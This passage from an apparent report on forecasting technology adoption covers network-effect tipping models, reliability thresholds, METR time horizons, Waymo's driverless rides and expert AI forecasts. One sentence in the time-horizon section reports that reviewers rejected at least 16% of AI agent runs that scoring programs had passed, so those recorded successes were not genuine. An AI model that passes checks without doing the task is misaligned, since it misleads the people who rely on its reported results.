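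Zero subscribers is a stable outcome at any positive price, so a cheap, reliable service that most people would enjoy can fail because nobody wants to be first. Rohlfs considered giving the service away for a limited time, but warned that "half measures are worse than useless" because the company loses both its money and the network if the free users fall short of the critical mass. Another option is a low introductory price that rises as the network grows.

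Most people also care more about some users than others, so Rohlfs extended the model to groups whose members communicate only with one another. Each group then has its own critical mass, and with ten groups there can be as many as 1,024 stable outcomes, depending on which groups take off. This makes starting easier, since a company can build up one group at a time. Schmalensee points out that Facebook did so by launching at universities, and that Waze needed enough drivers in each city, not in the country as a whole. But separate critical masses also mean that a national survey of valuations isn't enough for a forecast.

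### Can experiments predict tipping?

Researchers can observe only one history of a real market. Salganik, Dodds and Watts created several histories in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They let 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

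Popular songs became more popular when people could see download counts, and the songs that succeeded differed between groups of listeners. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of a random grid. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues conclude that more skill or information could not remove this uncertainty.

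A later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed people false download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered. These experiments tested people's influence on one another's taste. A song doesn't become more useful when a stranger downloads it, as a telephone does when a stranger gets one. The experiments also concern which song wins, so they provide less evidence about whether total demand for music is predictable.

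Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large a minority must be to overturn an established convention. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, they paid ten groups of 20 people to agree on a name for a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers joined and always used a different name. The minority succeeded when it made up about 25% or more of the group, and failed when it was smaller.

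The researchers used a model to predict the critical size before testing it. But they expect that size to vary between settings, so 25% isn't a general rule for products or policies. Their confederates also never gave up, whereas real early adopters of an unpopular messaging service can stop using it.

### When the incentives are known

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) provide the most direct test of forecasting in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*. They divided 1,020 students into 54 small societies, most with 20 members. In each round the computer paired people at random, and each person chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but over time one person after another began to earn more from green, until everyone did. Partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was higher for the one whose colour was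 rarer in the society, so the first people to switch lost the most.

The model gives the share of people who must switch before it pays everyone else to follow:

tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

Here b is the gain from choosing one's preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty. If b is 14% of p, the threshold is 43%. If b is 40% of p, the threshold is 30%. Some people will switch earlier because they enjoy risk, dislike conforming or hope to persuade others. Under plausible assumptions about how many people do this, the model predicts that societies will change if the threshold is below about 35% and will not change if it is much higher.

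| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from switching | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants chose the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of which colour people preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller societies | 43% | 3 of 6 |
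| Reward for the earliest to switch | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster information about others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly classified 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows. Half of them switched, so this is much better than guessing. Andreoni and colleagues partly fitted the model to these results, but it also did well when they fitted it to some conditions and used it to predict others. It also correctly classified all of Centola's groups.

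In the lower rows, the tipping threshold was 43%, as in the baseline, yet the number of societies that changed ranged from one to five out of six. A poll showing that most people wanted green was enough to move most societies, without changing what anyone would earn. (VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a later summary by the same researchers, counts ten successes instead of nine for the poll and public information together.) Predicting the outcome therefore required knowing what people expected of one another as well as their incentives. The model's 96% success rate is for predicting whether a society would change, not in which round.

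### Preferences that people hide

The students knew how fast preferences were changing. In many real cases, though, people conceal what they want. The economist Timur Kuran argued in 1991 that this explains why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone. Under a repressive government, people who oppose it have good reason to support it in public. Each would join the opposition openly once enough others had, but neither their neighbours nor the government can observe that threshold.

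Kuran's example has ten citizens, whose thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100% of the population. The citizen with a threshold of 0 protests, but nobody follows because one protester is only 10% of the population. If a small grievance then lowers one citizen's threshold from 20% to 10%, that person joins, and the opposition grows step by step to 90%. The arithmetic is the same as Granovetter's, but Kuran adds a reason why nobody, including the citizens themselves, could have counted the thresholds beforehand, which is that each citizen underestimated how many others were discontented.

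In a survey a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5% said they had expected it. Plenty of evidence of earlier discontent appeared afterwards, but it is less reliable than it looks because people who had supported the old government now had reason to say they had always opposed it.

Hidden preferences matter less for most consumer products, such as fax machines, because people rarely risk punishment by admitting they want one. They can still matter for products or practices that carry a stigma. Granovetter mentions family planning in villages where women kept their use of contraception private. Enough women might already have been using it to pass other women's thresholds without those women knowing. An anonymous survey could help a forecaster if people trusted it, and publishing the results might itself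 start the change, as the poll did in the laboratory.

### A slower start and a steeper rise

The fax machine is a standard example of a product with a strong network effect. In 1995 the economists Nicholas Economides and Charles Himmelberg applied a model related to Rohlfs's to the American fax market and concluded that demand depended strongly on how many machines were already in use. They emphasised the smallest network that could exist at any price. In the simple version of Rohlfs's model, that is half the population. No stable network is possible until the price falls to 0.25, and a network of 10% of people would not be stable at any price.

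Whether the market makes that jump depends on what buyers expect. Rohlfs's customers rented their equipment and could leave at any time, so they only had to consider the network's current size. Schmalensee notes that someone buying a fax machine also had to guess how many others would buy one later. The market can start growing as soon as a large network becomes possible if buyers are confident, but it can stay near zero long after that if they wait for proof. Economides and Himmelberg also had data from the years when sales took off, which a forecaster in 1980 would not have had.

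Goldenberg, Libai and Muller argued in *The Chilling Effects of Network Externalities* (2010) that network effects slow the early spread of a product, because potential buyers wait for others to go first. In their simulations, adoption surged later but often not enough to make up for the delay, so network effects reduced the present value of a new product's profits.

To add network effects to the falling-price example, suppose each person would pay only half their usual maximum if nobody else had the product, and that this amount rises steadily to the full maximum as adoption approaches 100%. People decide what they would pay based on the previous year's adoption. The price again starts at $400 and falls 20% a year.

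| Year | Price | Adoption without network effect | Adoption with network effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $205 | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| 4 | $164 | 16.2% | 0.9% |
| 5 | $131 | 29.4% | 2.8% |
| 6 | $105 | 46.2% | 7.7% |
| 7 | $84 | 63.7% | 18.8% |
| 8 | $67 | 78.7% | 40.3% |
| 9 | $54 | 89.3% | 70.4% |
| 10 | $43 | 95.5% | 91.5% |

The network effect delays adoption by about three years at first, but by year 10 the product with it has almost caught up with the product without it. Without the network effect, adoption in years 1 to 3 was 1.0%, 3.0% and 7.6%. With it, adoption in years 4 to 6 was 0.9%, 2.8% and 7.7%. Three years after each of these periods, adoption had reached 46% without the network effect and 70% with it. A forecaster who knew only the sales history would have given both products the same forecast, so an estimate of the network effect has to come from knowledge of how people use the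 product.

In this example, the product is worth half its full value to its only user. If it were worth nothing to that person, as with a telephone, adoption would never begin without some push, such as a free trial or a group of friends joining at the same time.

### Better machines that nobody could use

A missing complement can delay adoption much as a shortage of other users can, but it is often easier to foresee. Business strategy researchers Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor studied ten generations of lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns on computer chips, over about 40 years and interviewed around 30 people in the industry. Kapoor described the results to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication.

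Every new technology in the study performed better than the one it was meant to replace, yet some spread quickly, some took many years and some never became widespread. Differences in performance explained only a small part of the variation in how they spread. One new technology performed three or four times as well as its predecessor, but something else users needed was not good enough. Kapoor compares it to an excellent camera with only poor film available.

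Adner and Kapoor found that the old technology also matters, because it can hold its position for longer if its components and complements can still improve. A new technology spreads fastest when it works with existing complements and the old one has little room to improve, and slowest when its own complements are missing and the old one keeps getting better. Hybrid cars gained customers faster than fully electric cars partly because they could use existing filling stations. Better engines also made petrol cars harder to replace.

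The industry's forecasts were usually too optimistic. In their published plans, companies expected new equipment to enter widespread use in three to five years, but this often took twice as long and in many cases never happened. The companies had expert knowledge and were investing hundreds of millions of dollars, so they had the means and the motive to get the dates right.

An engineer could have listed the missing complements when each plan was written, which makes this delay more predictable than a hidden threshold. Estimating when another company would supply them was harder. The study also covers only one industry with a few very large customers, and the researchers already knew which technologies had succeeded. Kapoor said they could not yet forecast technologies as well as they wanted, and planned to test the approach on cars.

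### Do tipping points give a warning?

Some researchers look for signs of an approaching tipping point in the data without trying to measure anyone's threshold. The method comes from physics and ecology. As a system nears a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Its fluctuations therefore become larger (rising variance), and each observation becomes more like the previous one (rising autocorrelation).

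In Rohlfs's model, an established network recovers more slowly from a loss of users when it is closer to collapse. At a price of 0.16, the network is stable at 80% adoption. If an accident drives away five percentage points of users, the shortfall is only 1.3 points after one round. At a price of 0.24, the stable level is 60%, and the same loss leaves a shortfall of 3.6 points after one round. An observer could tell from the slower recovery that the second network was closer to the collapse price of 0.25.

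In the same model, there is no such warning before take-off. Having no users remains stable at every positive price, and a small group of subscribers disappears in the next round whether or not the service is about to succeed. A falling price only reduces the initial share of people needed to start the network, from 20% at a price of 0.16 to about 5% at 0.05. If a company starts the network suddenly, for example by giving away its product, there is also no gradual change beforehand to detect.

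Granovetter's crowd would show some warning signs before take-off. Each extra rioter brings in about 0.2 others in the next round when the standard deviation of thresholds is 10, and about 0.7 when it is 12, so a disturbance lasts longer at 12. This warning depends on adoption having settled at a low but positive level where other people's behaviour already affects it.

Electric cars may be such a case. In *Early Opportunity Signals of a Tipping Point in the UK's Second-hand Electric Vehicle Market*, Boulton, Buxton and Lenton studied daily views of advertisements on a British car sales website from 2018 to 2023. The share of views going to electric cars rose sharply when petrol prices jumped, then fell back. Over time it took longer to fall back, and its variance and autocorrelation increased. In the cheaper and middle price ranges, these trends reversed in 2023, which the researchers interpret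 as a sign that this part of the market had already tipped.

This is suggestive, but some of it has simpler explanations. A share that rises from nearly zero will usually fluctuate more in absolute terms, even if no tipping point is near. The supply of used electric cars, their prices and the website itself may also have changed. People can also look at advertisements for cars they don't intend to buy.

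A forecaster would need to know how often the signals that precede tipping also appear in markets that never tip, and can't learn this from a single successful market. Even a reliable signal would show only that the market was becoming easier to move, not when it would tip. Andreoni and colleagues suggest testing such methods in laboratory societies, where researchers can repeat the same situation many times and count the false alarms.

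### What can be measured beforehand?

In 1977 David Dozier tried to predict adoption from individual thresholds, using records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier estimated how thresholds depended on the women's characteristics in 18 villages, then used the results to predict adoption in the other five. Granovetter reports that the threshold model did worse than ordinary statistical methods when those characteristics explained less than half the variation in thresholds. When they explained more than half, it did far better, and many of its predictions were almost exactly right.

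However, some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the period Dozier was predicting, so this was not a true forecast. It also relied on 18 villages where adoption had already happened. The maker of a new kind of product has no comparable places to learn from, although a company entering a new city or country may.

Without earlier cases, a forecaster can ask people what they would pay if half their friends or suppliers had joined. The answers will be rough, but how much their inaccuracy matters depends on the price. The table compares results from the simple version of Rohlfs's model under the original valuations and with every valuation lowered by 10%.

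| Price | Critical mass and stable network, original valuations | Critical mass and stable network, valuations 10% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11% and 89% | 13% and 87% |
| 0.16 | 20% and 80% | 23% and 77% |
| 0.24 | 40% and 60% | No network survives |

At a price of 0.10, even a rough survey is enough to predict that a network will reach nearly 90% of people if it gets started. At 0.24, a 10% error in the survey is the difference between a network that reaches 60% of people and no network, so a forecaster should give both outcomes a substantial probability. At either price, the forecaster can't learn from the survey when someone will bring together the first 11% or 40% of people.

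## Can a reliability threshold be located in advance?

Someone deciding whether to rely on a machine can often work out how frequently it must succeed without knowing what anyone else will do. The calculation needs only the value of a success, the cost of a failure and the cost of each use. This works well for many office tasks, but it was much less help in forecasting driverless cars because regulators and other road users also influenced how safe the cars had to be.

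### The break-even success rate

Suppose a success is worth V to the user, a failure costs L, and each use costs c whether or not it works. If the tool succeeds with probability p, the average gain per use is

pV − (1 − p)L − c

which is positive when

p > (L + c) / (V + L)

If a tool is free to use and saves $10 each time it works, but a failure costs $90, it saves money overall only when it fails less than 10% of the time. If a failure costs $990, that threshold drops to 1%. A forecaster who puts the cost of a failure at $90 when it is really $990 will predict adoption more than three years too early if the tool's failure rate halves every year.

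Checking can lower the threshold a great deal. Suppose a check costs k and catches a fraction d of failures before they do any harm. The average loss from a failure drops to (1 − d)L, and the tool pays when

p > ((1 − d)L + c + k) / (V + (1 − d)L)

| Cost of a failure | Checking | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | None | 90% |
| $90 | Costs $1, catches 90% of failures | 53% |
| $990 | None | 99% |
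| $990 | Costs $1, catches 90% of failures | 92% |
| $990 | Costs $1, catches 99% of failures | 55% |
| $990 | Costs $5, catches 99% of failures | 75% |

These figures apply when the user throws away failures and the check never rejects good work. If checking costs $10 or more, the tool never saves money, however reliable it is. Post-editing brought machine translation into commercial use in the same way, because translators could correct drafts that no client would have accepted uncorrected.

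Often the alternative to the tool is a person, who also makes mistakes. If the person succeeds with probability q and costs w per task, the tool is the better choice when

p > q − (w − c) / (V + L)

If a success is worth $1,000 more than a failure and the tool saves $10 a task, the tool can fail one percentage point more often than the person and still be worth using.

### How errors build up over a long task

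Each step must be far more reliable in a task with many steps than in a task with few. If every step succeeds with probability s, and a single error ruins the result, a task of n steps succeeds with probability sⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

If a user needs a 50-step task to succeed nine times in ten, a tool that is 95% reliable per step is useless to them, while one that is 99.9% reliable per step is more than good enough. Steady improvement in per-step reliability can therefore produce a sudden rise in the number of tasks the tool is useful for.

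The formula assumes that errors are independent and cannot be corrected. If a system with 95% reliability per step corrects nine errors in ten, its effective reliability rises to 99.5% per step, and its success rate over 50 steps rises from 8% to 78%.

Errors may also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose a system gets 99.9% of steps right in half of all tasks and 90.1% in the other half. Its average is still 95%, but it completes about 48% of 50-step tasks, compared with 8% if errors were spread evenly. A firm that can tell the two kinds of task apart could already hand over half its work.

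Dependence between errors can also lower reliability. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier mistakes raised the error rate of later steps in language models that did not reason before answering. When Qwen3 reasoned first, its accuracy stayed fairly stable over 100 turns. Asking a model to reconsider its work does not always help, because it may change correct answers to wrong ones.

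### What does a time horizon measure?

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures success on whole tasks, so it doesn't need to assume anything about the steps. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software, each with a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent on each task several times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

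According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works.

In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours and the 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 80% figure is so much shorter because success declines gradually as tasks get longer. METR's curve has roughly the form

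success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4 to the power 1/b. With b equal to 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and METR's May figures, which differ by a factor of eight, imply a flatter curve with b of about 0.67.

The curve is flat partly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A business whose tasks were all like those in the first third would have found GPT-5 far more reliable than its horizon suggests.

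Many uses need a success rate above 80%, where the figures give little guidance. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, so its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. The table applies both models to a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task, METR-style curve | Longest task, constant half-life |
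|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | 44 seconds | 10 minutes |

The half-life model does not match the 80% figure of 1.5 hours, but it fits the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet better, whose 50% and 80% horizons METR put at about 55 and 20 minutes. At 99%, the two models differ by a factor of 14. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

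### The latest horizons

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is already well above the 24 hours that *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave as a January forecast for the end of the year. The length of task that models can finish now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

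If horizons at every success rate keep doubling at that pace, a forecaster can estimate when agents will become dependable at tasks they now complete half the time. Given the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in METR's May figures, agents would reach 80% reliability on those tasks after three doublings, or about 11 months. They would reach 99% in just under two years on the half-life model and three years on the METR-style curve.

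The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their level. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. METR (2026) acknowledges that when it enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Some recorded successes are also not genuine. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the scoring programs had passed on tasks longer than eight hours.

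### Why real work is harder than the benchmark

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and the people it times are new to the task. An experienced employee already knows the project, so a job that takes them two hours might take a newcomer a day. Much office work also involves other people and has no automatic scoring. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, reports that agents struggled where they got no clear feedback or had to look for information.

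The November update added tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supplies figures from real work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents finished for the company's researchers without anyone stepping in:

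| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On a curve as flat as the one above, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would complete about 85% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half. The comparison is rough, because the researchers may have used weaker models for some tasks or delegated problems nobody could have solved. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a larger gap at 80% success, with benchmark-based horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. But the benchmark figures are Naam's extrapolations from the models' scores on another index, not METR measurements.

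OpenAI's researchers used agents heavily even though success rates were below 50%. In October, the average researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day, and the median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. A researcher can run several agents at once and discard the failures, so a failure does little harm and the break-even success rate is low. The same agent would be useless to someone who could not recognise a bad result.

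### How accurate do people want AI to be?

Asking people directly seems an obvious way to find their thresholds. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) uses a September 2024 online survey of 300 adults in four English-speaking countries. Among the 170 people in its main comparison, 24.1% said accurate results from AI tools were "extremely important" at work, while 8.8% said so of their private lives. Including those who answered "very important" raises the shares to 67% and 33%.

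The direction of the difference is believable, because mistakes at work can lose money and damage reputations. But the sample is small, and its size is uncertain because the paper's table of missing answers implies that at least 215 people answered both questions, not 170.

A forecaster also can't turn "extremely important" into a success rate. One person might mean 95% and another 99.9%, and survey respondents decided for themselves what counted as accurate. People who relied heavily on AI at work were less likely to hold it to a stricter standard there than at home. Experience may have made them comfortable with occasional errors, or tolerant people may have adopted it first. If experience changes people's standards, forecasters can't find the threshold at which people eventually adopt a product by surveying them before they have used it.

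### Self-driving cars: what forecasters expected

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that is very hard to program. Six years later, Google revealed that its experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with people ready to take over. Many forecasters then predicted that self-driving cars would arrive sooner than they did.

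| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | A large driverless ride service in 2021 | Argo AI, Ford's self-driving partner, closed in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless rides in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for them in San Francisco in 2022, and GM stopped funding the service in 2024 |
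| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 new Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | About 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

Analysts who weren't selling cars were also too optimistic. The research firm IHS Automotive forecast in 2014 that carmakers would sell about 230,000 self-driving cars in 2025, and two years later it raised the figure to almost 600,000. In 2025 carmakers sold hardly any cars that could drive without supervision.

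Brin's forecast was much better than Musk's. The public got a service after eight years instead of the five Brin predicted, but only in a few suburbs. It was easier to predict when a car could first drive itself somewhere than when thousands of cars could do so almost everywhere.

Compounding errors help explain why. A car that makes a serious mistake once every 10,000 miles would complete a 100-mile demonstration without one 99% of the time, and its passengers would reasonably be impressed. But a fleet of such cars would make about 3,300 serious mistakes over 33 million miles, the distance Waymo's fleet drove in California in three months in the summer of 2026.

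### How safe do driverless cars have to be?

The earlier formula for replacing a person gives a lenient threshold. Suppose a driverless ride saves $10 in wages and a death costs society $10 million. The saving would then justify one extra death per million rides. About 1.1 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven. Waymo's rides in California average 4.25 miles, so at that rate there would be one death in about 21 million rides. On this calculation, driverless cars would be worth having even if they killed about 20 times as many people per mile as human drivers do.

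No government would accept the reliability threshold that a rider or company would reach by comparing costs. The passengers and the company get most of the benefit, while a pedestrian who has agreed to nothing bears part of the risk. The comparison also leaves out injuries and how people feel about a machine killing someone. The threshold that mattered was therefore much stricter, and a forecaster could not have derived it from fares and wages.

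Published comparisons suggest that Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers. The company's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than it would expect from human drivers. Waymo's staff took part in both studies, and the cars drove mostly in cities with mild weather, but the differences are too large to be explained by modest errors in the human figures.

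More recent data come from California's public utilities regulator, which counts any contact as a collision, however slight. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That was the lowest rate in the seven quarters of data, down from about ten in the previous quarter. Police records of human crashes omit most light contacts, so they can't fairly be compared with Waymo's figures.

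Waymo's cars still need frequent help. Remote staff assisted a stopped car 161,824 times in the same quarter, about four times per 100 rides, or roughly once every 200 miles. A collision of any kind happened once every 166,000 miles. A car that stops for remote help causes a delay instead of a possible accident, so the service can operate safely with software that can't handle every situation alone. Forecasters who assumed that a car would have to manage everything by itself were looking for a stricter threshold than Waymo had to meet.

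### Who else decides?

Regulators can shut down a service that riders are happy to use. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it judged that the company had withheld information about the accident. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. The company therefore needed to be reliable in its reports to regulators as well as on the road, and crashes per mile don't measure that.

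Waymo kept its permits and continued to grow. Something similar had happened in Arizona in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian and the governor suspended Uber's tests but not Waymo's. Before these cases, an analyst could reasonably have expected one serious accident to halt the whole industry.

California also requires a company to show that it can cover $5 million in damages before its driverless cars use public roads. A company with a poor crash record would have to pay more for insurance and might not find an insurer at all, so safety affects the cost of each ride as well as the permit. Insurers have to set a price before they have data from many claims, which gave Waymo a reason to share its data with Swiss Re.

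Public hostility has had more direct effects. A crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to a Waymo car in February 2024, and people burnt several more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. The protests reduced Waymo's ridership in California until September, according to an analysis that Hubbard cites. Immigration raids, rather than the cars' driving, had set off the protests, so a perfect safety record would not have prevented the loss.

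### One area at a time

Because permission comes area by area, driverless rides have spread in steps. In August 2026, California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion from five counties to 18. In September, the company was gradually admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Tens of thousands of people had signed up in advance. On 14 October, anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could download the app and request a ride (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Later that month, the company added almost 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

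Wider coverage does not immediately bring more rides. The area in Waymo's California filing more than tripled in the third quarter of 2026, yet rides fell by 3%. Cars without a passenger drove 47.9% of all miles, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Some of those cars may have been preparing for new areas, and others may have been empty because there were more cars than people who wanted a ride.

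Waymo's weekly rides in California show how misleading a short record can be:

| Period in 2026 | Rides a week |
|---|---|
| April (previous peak) | 330,400 |
| June | about 315,000 |
| July and August | about 288,000 |
| September | about 357,000 |

Much of the dip probably occurred because Waymo had kept off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Someone who fitted an S-curve in August would have concluded that the market was full. September's figure was 50% higher than a year earlier but only 8% above the April peak, so the recovery does not show whether growth in the older areas is slowing.

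National totals combine cities at very different stages, so a forecaster would do better to predict when each new area will open from permits and company announcements, then use ride growth in earlier cities to estimate how quickly ridership will grow there. Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes, but The Last Driver License Holder's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) describes Bloomberg's attempt to estimate them for each metropolitan area.

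### What can a trial show before launch?

A user who knows the break-even success rate must still test whether the tool reaches it. If a tool fails with probability f, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives the number of consecutive successes needed to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below f.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed without a failure |
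|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles | about 270 million miles |

An office can try a tool on 29 of its own tasks in an afternoon and on 299 in a few weeks. When the stakes are moderate, it can therefore locate the threshold and test whether the tool has passed it before relying on the tool. The trials have to resemble the work the tool will do, and someone has to judge the results correctly, which is easy for a sum and hard for a legal argument.

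Nobody can locate a reliability threshold for road deaths before launch. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover 270 million miles. Researchers at RAND published a similar calculation in 2016. Waymo would need two years even at the pace it drove in California in the third quarter of 2026. Each major software change also makes the earlier miles weaker evidence about the current cars. Companies can learn sooner from minor collisions and simulations, but only if these predict fatal crashes.

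Regulators therefore had to let driverless cars onto the road before anyone could know how many people they would kill. Starting with a few cars in one area limited the harm if they proved dangerous and gave regulators the mileage they needed to judge the next application.

How people use agents can also change their measured success rate. Once agents can handle short research tasks, people may give them harder ones, and the rate can fall even as the agents improve. People may instead learn which tasks to keep for themselves, which raises the rate. OpenAI's researchers changed the mix of tasks they delegated between March and October 2026, so the rate may have risen because the agents improved, because the researchers got better at choosing what to delegate, or both.

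## How have forecasts of AI adoption fared?

Experts have recently forecast AI adoption more accurately than AI capabilities. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems reached several performance milestones months or years earlier than a large expert panel expected, while Americans' use of AI at work stayed fairly close to the panel's forecast path. The panel's main adoption forecasts are for 2027 and 2030, so it is too early to score them. But survey data already suggest that, however many new users there are, the 2030 forecast can come true only if people use AI for much more of their work.

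### What the experts predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About once a month, they answer five or six questions, often giving a median forecast and a range. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. It also offers prizes for accuracy.

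One question is what share of US work hours generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) will assist. The experts' median forecasts were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market page that quotes the institute's results. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the 2030 figure would be 9% or lower and a 25% chance that it would be above 28%. The experts' own medians also varied, with a quarter of experts at 9% or less and another quarter at 30% or more. The public's median was 10%.

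The panellists started from a figure that turned out to be too low. The institute told them that generative AI assisted 2% of work hours, a figure from an early version of a paper on a national survey. A later version put the share in November 2024 between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The panellists forecast a share of 18% by 2030, which is nine times the figure they were given but only about 4.4 times the revised midpoint. If the midpoint is right, the share they forecast for 2025 had already been reached when they made the forecast.

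It is hard to say what the forecasters would have answered with the right baseline. One who expected use to grow ninefold would have said 37%, while one who pictured a working day in 2030 and estimated the hours would still have said 18%.

### What the surveys have found since

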